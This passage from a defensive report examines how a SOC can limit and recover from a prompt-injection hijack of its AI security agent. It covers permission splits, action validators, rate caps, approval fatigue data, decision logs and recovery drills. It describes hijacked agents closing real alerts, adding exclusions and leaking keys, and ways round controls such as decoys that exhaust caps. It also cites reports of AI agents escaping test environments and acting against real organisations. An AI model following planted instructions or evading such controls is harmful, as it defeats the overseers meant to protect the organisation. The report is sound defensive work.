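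Labels are worth adding because they take little work, provided that outsiders can't edit them. They can't replace enforced limits, because even with both kinds of help, Qwen3.5-397B used a high-privilege tool in 39.3% of scenarios. If the company had removed those tools, the figure would have been zero. Planted text could also give an agent a reason to ignore the label.

### The harms left for each identity

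With all of these limits in place, a hijacked agent at the invented company could still do the following:

| Identity | Harm that remains | Harm that the split removes |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Close real alerts, up to all 1,000 in a day | Searching other systems' logs; isolating computers; disabling accounts |
| Investigation | Mislead analysts; leak what it reads through any channel left open | Closing alerts; changing computers or accounts |
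| Response | Isolate healthy laptops or lock out ordinary staff; fail to contain an intruder | Closing alerts; adding exclusions; isolating servers; disabling responders |

Planted text can't directly hijack ordinary software that holds the response identity, but a false verdict from another agent can still lead that software to cause the harm listed in that row.

The remaining harms come from the agent doing its own job wrongly. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) describe a system with the same limit. It hides high-risk tools until trusted evidence shows that the agent may use them, but they state that it doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a tool after legitimate authorisation or giving an authorised tool the wrong target.

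No role can permit closing false alarms but not alerts about real attacks, because the service that checks the permission can't distinguish them. The company could prevent the agent from closing alerts about real attacks by removing the triage identity's right to close any alerts. Analysts would then have to handle another 900 alerts a day, which would take 150 hours at ten minutes each.

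## Limiting individual actions

An agent with narrow permissions can still use them on the wrong computer or on too many computers. The company can put its own software between the agent and the security products to refuse such requests. Help Net Security reports that specialists from Amazon's cloud business and SANS think the most critical design pattern for agent security is for this software to refuse requests by default.

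| Limit | Harm it stops | Harm it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | Commands the company never chose to allow | A listed action used for the wrong reason |
| Checked arguments | Malformed targets and hidden extra commands | A well-formed request against the wrong computer |
| Protected assets | Isolating domain controllers or locking out responders | Harm to anything not on the list |
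| Rate cap | Mass isolation | A few well-chosen targets |
| Automatic expiry | Disruption that outlasts the hijack | Leaks, and anything done before the expiry |
| Human approval | Bad requests that the approver recognises | Bad requests that look reasonable |

None of these limits stops a hijacked agent from doing nothing when it should act.

### Fixed actions and checked arguments

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a security agent whose model chooses from six actions and names the target, such as an address or a process number, but never writes a command. The six actions are blocking an address, stopping a program, quarantining a file, deleting a file, disabling a user and running a prepared script.

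Ordinary software does the rest. It confirms that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, then inserts the target into a ready-made command for the operating system. Before running anything, it checks that the command uses only permitted programs and contains no characters that could add another command.

An intruder therefore can't get the agent to run a command they wrote, but they can still try to influence which action and target the model chooses.

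The system also screens text before the model reads it, using a separate call to a language model to check whether a log entry merely describes an attack or contains instructions from an attacker. Koutidis and colleagues tested this filter on 200 adversarial texts and 1,000 ordinary log lines. The same model recognised 25.0% of the adversarial texts without the filter and 94.5% with it. The filter wrongly blocked one ordinary line (0.1%).

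The median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because text that passes needs three model calls instead of one. Using a smaller model as a first check cut the median to 0.18 seconds but lowered detection to 58.0%. Simple pattern matching recognised all 50 texts that the researchers had disguised, for example with encoding or lookalike letters. Adding it to the full filter raised overall detection only to 95.0%, because most of the texts the filter missed weren't disguised.

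The 94.5% figure probably overstates how well the filter would protect a SOC. The researchers took the adversarial texts from public collections of harmful requests that models should refuse, and wrapped them in log formats. They didn't use cover stories like those that led Canale's models to close real cases. The 25.0% is also a detection rate, so the unprotected agent wouldn't necessarily have obeyed the other 75%.

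A company that uses such a filter should send blocked alerts to an analyst. If the filter discards them, an intruder can hide an alert by planting text that the filter is sure to catch.

### The live test

Koutidis and colleagues also ran the agent on 54 alerts from three simulated attacks. The agent proposed 41 actions. The researchers had set the system to require approval for every action, and it carried out none of them.

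| Simulated attack | Actions proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 address blocks | Right action and right target |
| Malicious command shell | 1 program to stop | Right action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 4 address blocks | Wrong action; the agent should have disabled the account |

In the command-shell case, the model took the target from the wrong field of the alert. The researchers say the validator would have rejected the request because the target had the wrong format. In the valid-account case, all four requests used a permitted action with a correctly formatted address, so neither the list nor the validator would have stopped them. Blocking the attacker's address was harmless, but it would have left him with a working account.

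The validator caught the wrong target only because the model gave something that wasn't a process number. If the model had given another running program's process number, the request would have had the right format. Similarly, the invented company's backup server has a valid address, so a request to block it would pass.

The company can reduce this risk by blocking the agent from acting on any computer other than the one named in the alert. That doesn't help if an intruder has made a healthy server look infected, because the alert then names that server.

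The test included very little planted text, so it mainly shows how the limits handle mistakes that no attacker caused. The time from alert to proposed action ranged from 19 to 58 seconds.

### Checking a response against policy

A request can use a permitted action on the right computer and still break the company's rules, for example by restoring it before anyone has collected evidence from it. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker for such rules on 200 closed incidents from a financial company's SOC.

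Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 proposed a response to each incident, once with the company's rules in the prompt and once without, producing 800 plans. The models could choose from five actions: collecting evidence, isolating a computer, restoring a computer, resetting administrators' credentials and blocking an outside address. Isolating or restoring a computer required approval.

Putting the rules in the prompt had opposite effects on the two models. The share of plans that broke a rule rose from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2. The researchers didn't establish why. Every violation used an action from the permitted list, so a fixed list alone would have stopped none of them.

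The checker, which is ordinary software, removed all 466 unapproved actions. Of these, 431 would have restored a computer and 35 would have isolated one. No plan lost a step that analysts had taken in the same incident. That result may be partly due to the test's design, because the evidence of approval came from records of what the analysts did rather than from approval logs.

An analyst would have read each plan before anything happened and might have approved the action, so the 87% figure doesn't measure how many plans were dangerous. The checker can also hold an action for approval instead of removing it, which suits a SOC better when an infected computer needs isolating.

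The study shows that written instructions don't reliably limit an agent, even when nobody is trying to get around them. It didn't test planted text.

The rules could also require an action. Under one rule, the checker added isolation to the plan if the logs showed a particular kind of remote command shell. Such a rule can help when a hijacked agent ignores an intrusion, because the checker adds the missing step regardless of the model's conclusion. None of the 200 incidents triggered the rule, so the main results don't show how well it works. An intruder might also imitate the pattern to get a healthy computer isolated, so the other limits should apply to added actions too.

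### Protected assets

Some computers and accounts are too important for the agent to act on alone. At the invented company, these include the four domain controllers, the backup server and the accounts of the nine people who can undo the agent's actions. The company's software can keep a list of them and refuse any request that names one. For the same reason, Enriquez recommends safeguards that account for the target's privileges.

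An exclusion list protects an asset only from requests that pass through the software that enforces it. For example, Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* states that excluding an account stops automatic attack disruption from disabling it, but does not stop a response triggered by a custom detection rule. An agent that could write such rules might therefore get around the exclusion.

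A limit set on the protected computer itself covers more routes of attack. Microsoft has a preview feature that lets a company choose which remote response actions Defender will accept on a domain controller or other important system. The company makes this choice when it sets up Defender on that system, and nobody can change it after deployment. Microsoft says this prevents disruption by "overprivileged or compromised accounts", which would include a hijacked agent's account and a stolen analyst account.

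However, analysts lose the same remote actions. Microsoft also reports that intruders compromised a high-value asset, such as a domain controller, in more than 78% of the attacks it analyzed. A company that rules out remote isolation for its domain controllers needs another way to contain an intruder there, such as an administrator who can disconnect the machines by hand.

For less critical servers, requiring approval may be better than a complete ban. Microsoft Defender lets customers set a level of automation for each group of devices. At one level, it investigates alerts automatically but waits for approval before every repair. Microsoft says its human responders also work within limits set by the customer, taking no action on excluded devices or users and only advising the customer what to do.

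### Rate caps and expiry

A rate cap limits how quickly the agent can act. The table shows what three rates would allow if the invented company's agent could isolate any endpoint. The middle row uses Microsoft's limits on Defender's isolation API, which are 100 calls a minute and 1,500 an hour.

| Rate | Time to isolate four domain controllers | Computers isolated in 30 minutes | Time to isolate all 5,000 endpoints |
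|---|---|---|---|
| One a second | 4 seconds | 1,800 | 83 minutes |
| Microsoft's limit | Under 3 seconds | 1,500 | Just over 3 hours |
| Ten an hour, evenly spaced | 24 minutes | 5 | About 3 weeks |

The cap of ten an hour prevents mass isolation, but a hijacked agent could still isolate all four domain controllers without exceeding it. A cap low enough to protect them would make the agent almost useless for laptops, so the domain controllers need to be on the protected list.

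The cap has to count computers rather than requests. *MicrosoftAtpIsolateMachine* documents a script for Cortex XSOAR, Palo Alto Networks' automation product, that accepts a list of computers to isolate. If the agent could use that script, a cap on requests would count the isolation of thousands of laptops as one request. The cap should also space isolations out, because a limit of ten an hour would let the agent isolate ten computers in the first minute and ten more as soon as the next hour began.

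Koutidis and colleagues' system limits the number of actions in each batch and requires a waiting period before a rule can act on the same target again. The waiting period stops the agent from repeatedly disconnecting one computer, but only the batch limit slows an agent that moves from one computer to the next.

Caps also restrict the agent when it is right. With a cap of ten isolations an hour, isolating 200 laptops hit by ransomware would take 20 hours. An intruder could also use up the cap with decoys before starting the real attack. The software should page an analyst when the cap blocks a request, and analysts' own isolations shouldn't count towards the cap.

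Automatic expiry limits how many computers are isolated at once. If each isolation ends after four hours and the agent can start at most ten an hour, no more than 40 computers are isolated at the same time. Without expiry, a hijack that went unnoticed for a 60-hour weekend could leave 600 computers isolated. Extensions have to count towards the hourly limit, or the agent could renew every isolation indefinitely.

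An expiry time can also limit the harm from wrongly disabling an account or adding a bad exclusion. It can't recover leaked data or undo changes a script has made.

### How well people review requests

Requiring a person to approve each action can be a weak limit, because people who see many requests tend to approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

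A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results while making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the check comparing well. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs. Anthropic didn't test SOC analysts, who may be more careful with their own company's servers.

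If analysts did no better than the testers, they would approve about 86% of bad requests. In the damage estimate, the invented company's automated monitor let through 50%.

Automated checks make mistakes too. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's check with attacks designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. It was also running when Claude Code executed the attacker's program in the Friendly Fire experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

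People may review better when they get fewer and more substantial requests. The same users who refused 3% of permission requests rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, though some of those rejections were probably about quality rather than safety. It still makes sense for the company to reserve human approval for actions such as isolating a server, which might come up once a week, and to rely on caps and expiry for ordinary laptops.

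The guidance described by Help Net Security sends high-impact actions to a person whatever the agent's stated confidence, which planted text can raise.

### What the approver needs to see

Even a careful reviewer may approve a bad request if all the evidence comes from the agent, as the convincing false diagnoses in Pasquini and colleagues' tests suggest. Defender's isolation API requires a comment with each request, but the agent would write that comment, so it isn't independent evidence.

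The approval screen should get the important facts directly from other systems:

| What the approver needs to know | Where the software should get it |
|---|---|
| What the target is and who depends on it | The company's asset list |
| What happened on it | The original alert and raw events |
| Whether a claimed approval or maintenance job exists | The ticketing system |
| What else the agent has recently requested | The log of the software that checks requests |

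If the agent asks to isolate a domain controller, the approval screen might show that 5,000 endpoints depend on it and that the EDR service itself has raised no alert about it. The agent's explanation can appear below these facts, labeled as the agent's. An intruder can also plant text or fake evidence in raw events, so the approver should look for support from a source the intruder couldn't have influenced.

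The software should carry out exactly the request that the approver saw. If the agent later changes the target or adds computers, the software should require a new approval.

### Whether agents should have response permissions

The AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use AI agents for cyber defence at all. It argues that models can't distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions, and that better training won't fix this because the weakness comes from how they work. It says restricting an agent's autonomy may reduce the exposure but won't fully solve the problem, and that human oversight fails when people trust the agent too much or tire of its requests. It also warns against using an agent that reads untrusted data to inform security decisions, which would rule out many agents that only advise and have no response permissions.

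Security vendors reply that intruders move too fast for people. According to CrowdStrike's Global Threat Report (2026), criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first computer. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attacker began stealing data within four minutes of entry. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described an intruder who stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account, and urged companies to "use AI to defend at the speed of the adversary".

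CrowdStrike sells such defences, but its figures do show how a delay can help an intruder. An analyst who takes ten minutes to approve an isolation uses up about a third of the average 29 minutes. No approval would arrive in time to stop the fastest intruder. Koutidis and colleagues' agent might also be too slow, since it took at least 19 seconds just to propose an action.

The need for speed is a reason to automate containment, but that doesn't always require a security agent. Defender's automatic attack disruption isolated QNET's computer without one. Such automation can also cause disruption, as in Enriquez's test, but an intruder can't use it to add an exclusion or send out the case record unless the company has connected it to those actions.

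CrowdStrike's February report also gives some support to AI Now's concern. It says intruders planted malicious prompts in legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations, though it doesn't say that any of those tools were security agents.

Government guidance falls between the two positions. In May, CISA (2026) and partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice on adopting AI agents. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies recommend strict control of privileges, gradual deployment and human approval for high-impact actions.

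AI Now's argument is strongest for actions whose safety depends on the model's judgement, such as closing alerts. It is weaker for isolating a laptop, because a cap on isolations, a list of protected devices and an automatic expiry can limit the harm even if the model follows every planted instruction. Speed also matters more for isolation than for exclusions, which are rarely urgent.

The invented company can therefore decide separately for each kind of action. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes recording these decisions in a table with one row for each workflow, showing the agent's level of autonomy, the person responsible for it and when the permission expires. Zeltser suggests widening the agent's autonomy as it earns trust. Months of good decisions on ordinary alerts are weak evidence of how the agent would respond to planted text, so the company should test it with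 such text before each renewal.

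## Noticing a hijacked agent and undoing its actions

Even an agent with tight limits can do some harm, so the company has to be able to notice a hijack and reverse what the agent did. A hijack is hard to notice because the agent uses valid credentials and takes only the kinds of action the company has authorised. The SOC therefore has to look for actions that don't fit the case the agent was working on.

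### Signs and their innocent explanations

| Sign | Ordinary event that looks the same | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new exclusion soon after the agent read outside text | Tuning after a run of false alarms | Whether anyone asked for the change |
| A closure that later evidence contradicts | An honest mistake, or logs that arrived late | Whether other wrongly closed cases contain similar text |
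| An action on a computer or account absent from the case | The agent followed a real connection to it | Whether the raw logs show that connection |
| A message or request to an unusual destination | Research on a new threat, or a supplier's new address | What the agent sent |

The timing of an exclusion is weak evidence of a hijack by itself. At 1,000 alerts a day, the agent starts a new case every 86 seconds on average, so almost everything it does comes soon after reading outside text. A reviewer should look for a reason for the exclusion that didn't come from the alert, such as a change request in the ticketing system.

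False alarms are the main difficulty. If 1% of 1,000 ordinary cases a day show one of these signs, flagging them all will produce ten false alarms a day, perhaps in a year with no hijack. Requiring two independent signs, each present in 1% of cases, would reduce that to one false alarm every ten days. But signs tend to occur together in unusual cases, so the real number would be higher, and the SOC would miss any hijack that left only one sign. New exclusions are rare and harmful enough to check individually.

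The specialists cited by Help Net Security recommend collecting at least 30 days of an agent's activity before tuning detection rules, because software built to monitor people may flag an agent's normal behaviour as suspicious. If the agent is hijacked during those 30 days, the tuned rules could treat the hijacked behaviour as normal. The company can reduce that risk by allowing the agent only to give advice for the first month.

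### The decision log

The EDR log might show that the agent isolated a laptop at 2.14 a.m., but not what it had read at 2.13. To reconstruct the decision, an investigator needs a separate log with these fields:

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Everything the model read, with sources and times | Which text could have hijacked it |
| Model version and instructions | How to repeat the decision |
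| Tool called, with all its arguments | Exactly what the agent requested |
| Result, and the setting's previous value | What changed and how to restore it |
| Identity used, and the person it acted for | Whose authority the agent used |
| Approver, and the request on their screen | Whether a person approved this exact action |

The software around the model has to produce this log, just as it has to produce the marks on an agent's notes. It should send the log to a system that the agent's credentials can't reach. If the log stayed on the agent's own server, responders might erase it when they rebuilt that server. At 200 KB of text per alert, the company would store 200 MB a day, or 18 GB for 90 days.

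With this log, an investigator can rerun the case with and without the suspicious text. If the agent isolates the laptop in nine runs out of ten with the text and in none without it, the text caused the decision. The text might still be genuine evidence, so a person has to read it. The investigator shouldn't ask another agent to summarise the log, because the same text could hijack that agent too.

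A good log can also limit how much has to be shut down. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations that can't observe an AI system's reasons may not be able to work out how far an incident spread, and so may suspend far more than they need to.

### The recovery order

| Step | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent and cancel its queued requests | It could repeat whatever responders undo |
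| 2. Revoke its credentials and sessions | Another copy of the agent, or a thief with its token, could continue |
| 3. Restore responders' access | The remaining steps need people who can sign in |
| 4. Remove exclusions and suppression rules | Later checks rely on working detections |
| 5. Reopen closed cases | They help identify the computers and accounts to check |
| 6. Check commands run on computers | An intruder's programs may still be running |
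| 7. Replace exposed secrets | An intruder still on a computer could steal the new ones |

The company should prepare a single switch for the first two steps. According to Help Net Security, the specialists recommend doing four things at once: revoking credentials and sessions, blocking outbound connections, disabling tools and freezing the agent's state, and restricting data and increasing logging. Freezing the agent instead of deleting it preserves evidence of what it read.

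They also recommend "circuit breakers", which automatically suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold. An intruder could trip one deliberately to leave the SOC without its agent, so analysts should check for other intruder activity whenever an agent is suspended.

Stopping one agent may not be enough. NHI Management Group, an industry group that studies software identities, warns that other agents on a shared account keep their access, and that connected systems may have cached the stopped agent's authority. It also advises responders to log their own containment actions so investigators can tell them apart from the attacker's.

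Two situations change the order. If the agent has locked out everyone who could stop it, a responder has to begin with an emergency account. If it has leaked a powerful cloud key, responders should cancel that key immediately. NHI Management Group reports that attackers try publicly exposed AWS keys after 17 minutes on average, and sometimes after as little as nine. A key leaked to a single intruder might take more or less time to cause harm, but the company can't assume it has a day to respond.

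### Leaving exclusions until last

Suppose the agent at the invented company has excluded a folder on all 5,000 endpoints, hidden alerts about the intruder's remote-access program, and closed 12 alerts involving 20 computers. Responders may be tempted to start with the closed alerts, because those look most like an intrusion.

On Tuesday, responders reopen the alerts and scan the 20 computers. The antivirus skips the excluded folder and the suppression rule hides the EDR alerts, so the scans find nothing. On Wednesday, they replace 60 passwords. On Thursday, they remove the exclusion and the rule, scan again, and find the program on six of the computers. It has been recording what staff type, including their new passwords.

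The intruder has had two more days in the network, and the responders now have to repeat the work. At two hours per computer and 15 minutes per password, that takes 55 hours. They also have to search the other 4,980 endpoints, because the exclusion covered those too.

The suppression rule can cause a further problem if it runs whenever a case changes status, because it may close the reopened cases again.

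After removing an exception, responders still have to find out what it let through. They have to scan the affected computers again and, if the agent edited a detection query, run the original query over the period when the edited one was in use. To find every exception, they should compare the current settings with a copy from before the hijack rather than rely on the agent's notes.

### The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA

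NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the US government's new preferred term for AI. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies published the practices after a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

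The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. The right-hand column of the table applies the practices to the invented company and is not the agencies' assessment.

| Practice | Fit with a security agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Design and implement technical controls | Good for narrow permissions, network allowlists and a fast stop |
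| 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Good, especially severity scores and drills |
| 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Partial, because a hijacked agent's actions may look normal |
| 4. Validate and secure monitors | Good; the agent must not be able to silence its monitor |
| 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Good; the decision log does this |
| 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Good, but the company must also reverse lasting changes |
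| 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Good |
| 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Most important for a provider with many customers |
| 9. Notify government | Depends on the harm and the company's legal duties |
| 10. Share information publicly | Useful once the intruder is out |

Some of the detail applies only to AI developers. For example, the first practice includes restricting the channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights, but a company that rents a model doesn't hold its weights.

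A hijacked agent falls outside the document's main subject, the "control incident", which the agencies define as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, in breach of its operator's controls. In a footnote, they count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. A hijack can still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which NIST's existing response guide covers. The company should therefore not rely on the new definition to decide what staff must report.

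NIST plans to revise that older guide. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, announced a report that covers both attacks on AI systems and malfunctions. Remaining work includes collecting evidence and dividing responsibilities among a model's developers, deployers and users.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies recommend coordinating with affected parties and setting up channels for their reports, but compliance is voluntary. The invented company would usually be both the agent's operator and the victim, so the objection matters more for a security provider's customers.

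Johnson also reports a dispute over who should check the controls. The guidance recommends independent auditors, while critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say those companies already rely too much on a small group of little-known research organisations. A buyer of a security agent also has to decide who checks it, and should hire a tester who isn't paid by the vendor.

Much of the guidance depends on someone noticing the incident. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what agents can do. Verma is discussing agents that escaped from tests, but the company can measure its own ability to detect a hijack.

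### A drill that assumes a hijack

Robert Saul, who manages AWS's customer incident response team, warns in an abstract for NIST's May workshop (NIST, 2026) that organisations deploy AI faster than they update their response plans. Organisations can run drills to check whether their plans work.

The easiest way to start is with a discussion. In-Q-Tel (2026), a US technology investor, describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. The invented company could use a similar exercise to decide who may stop the agent at 3 a.m., but it would not learn how long stopping the agent takes.

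A practical drill can measure that. Two testers act as an agent that has already been hijacked, so nobody has to write planted text to hijack it. They send requests through the agent's normal tools, under its identity, and act only on spare computers, test accounts and fake secrets. Analysts know that drills will happen this month, but not when. Because they might dismiss a real attack as a drill, a manager who knows the schedule can tell them whether a suspicious event is part of one. The manager can also stop the drill.

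The company measures three times:

- **Time to notice** runs from the first request until someone suspects the agent.
- **Time to stop** runs from that suspicion until the services refuse the agent's requests.
- **Time to reverse** runs from then until responders have undone the last change.

The company runs four separate drills, so that discovering one action doesn't lead analysts to the others. These results are invented:

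| What the testers did | Time to notice | Time to stop | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated three spare laptops | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Closed ten test alerts | 14 hours | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Allowed a harmless file on one laptop | Not within seven days | Not measured | 1 minute |
| Sent a fake cloud key to an outside test address | 3 hours | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |

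The first row lowers the damage estimate for an agent with no cap, which assumed 4,800 isolated computers and 9,600 lost hours. Microsoft allows at most 1,500 isolations an hour, so an agent stopped after 50 minutes has isolated no more than 1,500 computers. If responders release them in the same order and at the same pace, each computer is offline for 50 minutes, and the total loss is 1,250 hours.

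If noticing the hijack took an hour longer, the agent could isolate 3,000 computers for 110 minutes each, a loss of 5,500 hours. At a 1% chance of success, the expected harm per attempt is 12.5 hours in the first case and 55 in the second. A slower stop does so much more harm because it increases both the number of computers isolated and the time each is offline.

The third row gives only a minimum. The company should enter at least seven days for an unnoticed allow entry.

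Drills can also test the estimate's assumption that a monitor stops half of bad requests. If the monitor stopped only three of ten in a drill, the estimated chance of success per attempt would rise from 1% to 1.4%. Ten requests are too few to rule out the original assumption, though, because a monitor that really stops half would stop three or fewer about 17% of the time. Drills don't measure how often planted text would hijack the agent, because they skip that step.

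These times are probably optimistic because staff were expecting a drill, so the company should repeat it at night and at weekends. It can't rely on another organisation's results instead, because results can vary widely, as they did in two attacks simulated by CISA (Geller, 2026, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*).

### Working without the agent

With the agent off, analysts would have to handle the 900 alerts it closes each day, which would take 150 hours at ten minutes each. Six analysts each working 40 hours a week have a combined 34 hours or so a day, averaged over seven days. They already spend about 17 of those hours on 100 other alerts, so they could take on only about 100 more, even if they stopped reviewing old closures. About 800 alerts a day would go unread.

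Analysts should therefore begin with alerts on servers and administrators' accounts, then those that the detection systems first marked as severe, and then any connected to the hijack. Ordinary rules can close some well-understood false alarms. ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, and its partner agencies note that simpler ways of handling repetitive tasks may carry less risk than an agent. The remaining alerts should stay open, because closing them just to clear the queue could hide the intruder's activity.

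The company should keep running any automatic containment that doesn't depend on the agent. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA issued new defensive guidance in December as attacks using AI spread. A SOC that has lost its agent would struggle to contain such attacks by hand. If triage and response have separate identities, the company may be able to stop only the hijacked one, once the decision log shows that the other is unaffected.

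Before restarting the agent, the company has to fix whatever let the hijack cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar after agents in one of its cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests and resumed most work after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designed the tests (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

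The invented company should also replay the original case to the repaired agent many times. An agent that follows the attacker's text 2% of the time has a 13% chance of passing 100 replays in a row, and about a 5% chance of passing 150. Passing is little evidence that the agent would resist differently worded text. Johnson reports that the October guidance calls for executives to be personally involved in decisions to restart, after being told the risks.

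A three-day outage would leave about 2,400 unread alerts, or 400 hours of work. The agent could help with these after it restarts, but the backlog may contain more of the intruder's text, so at first the agent should only recommend verdicts and have no permission to close alerts. The company can switch the agent off for one planned day each quarter to find out how well its analysts cope without it.
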